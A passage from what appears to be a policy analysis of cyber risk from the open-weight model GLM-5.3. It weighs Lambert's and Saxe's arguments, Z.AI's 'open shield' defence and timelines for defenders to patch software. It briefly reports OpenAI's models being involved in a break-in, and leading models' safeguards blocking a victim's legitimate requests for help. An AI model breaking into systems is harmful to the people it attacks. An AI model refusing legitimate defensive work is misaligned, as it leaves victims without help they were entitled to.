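Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers, though they accepted that defenders can also benefit. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned about open-weight models with such strong cyber skills. OpenAI, too, competes with Z.AI.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the end of October that the fears were exaggerated. By his account, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He suggested that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump.

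Some people had predicted much worse. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

Lambert wrote that article on 30 October, after so many serious software flaws had come to light that people were calling the month "Black October". He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He also pointed out that Epoch's Firefox exploit would be only one step in a real attack.

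Lambert was right that the predicted disaster hadn't happened, and he usefully treated the warnings as predictions that could fail. But a month or two was too short to judge them, since the British government didn't report the September increase until late November. His claim about a leak in April is weaker still. Defenders had 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues say Project Glasswing's participants used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws. If the leak had happened in April, attackers would have had the same tool before most of that work began.

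In July, Saxe questioned in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* whether advanced exploits were the right thing to worry about. He argued that most criminal operations don't depend on any single task, so a private agent that helps with many ordinary tasks could change them more than advanced exploits would. The autumn attacks fit his view better than they fit the fear of a flood of new exploits.

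Z.AI presents the release as help for defenders, who it says need an "open shield" because attackers can already reach so much. In August it said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The best evidence for its case is that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

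Z.AI counted the flaws itself, and it could scan other people's code without publishing its weights. The Hugging Face example is harder to dismiss, because strict safeguards had stopped a victim from getting help. That supports giving defenders dependable access to strong models, but it doesn't show that every attacker had to be given GLM-5.3 at the same time.

### Which sign justified action?

The announcement of 7 April came first, and it was enough to justify work that would be useful whichever developer caught up next. Suppose, as before, that testing takes 22 days, fixing the software at risk takes 90, and misuse begins on the day the weights come out. A defender who started on 7 April, 143 days before the release, would have finished 31 days early (143 − 22 − 90). One who waited for the chief executive's forecast would have finished 48 days late, and one who waited for Z.AI's announcement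 98 days late. CAISI's assessment removed the need for more testing, but a 90-day repair begun on 17 September would have ended 110 days after the release.

Z.AI's announcement was the first sign with a specific model, a measured capability level and an approximate date. It came too late for a long repair programme but justified several quick steps. Hosting companies could have prepared stricter account checks, and browser makers could have shortened the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Either step would have done little harm if it had proved unnecessary.

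Asking Z.AI to withhold the weights would have required stronger evidence, because many legitimate users would have lost access. CAISI and Anthropic published such evidence only after the release, when it was too late to ask. The two-week delay was shorter than the 22 days CAISI had needed for GLM-5.2, but the preliminary tests of Kimi K3 had taken only a week. An agreement to give government testers access on the day of an announcement would have made the delay more useful.

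Epoch's experiment came two months after the release, but it led to a repair before the public heard about it. The researchers could tell Mozilla exactly which product was at risk and which flaw to fix, and Mozilla could fix it.
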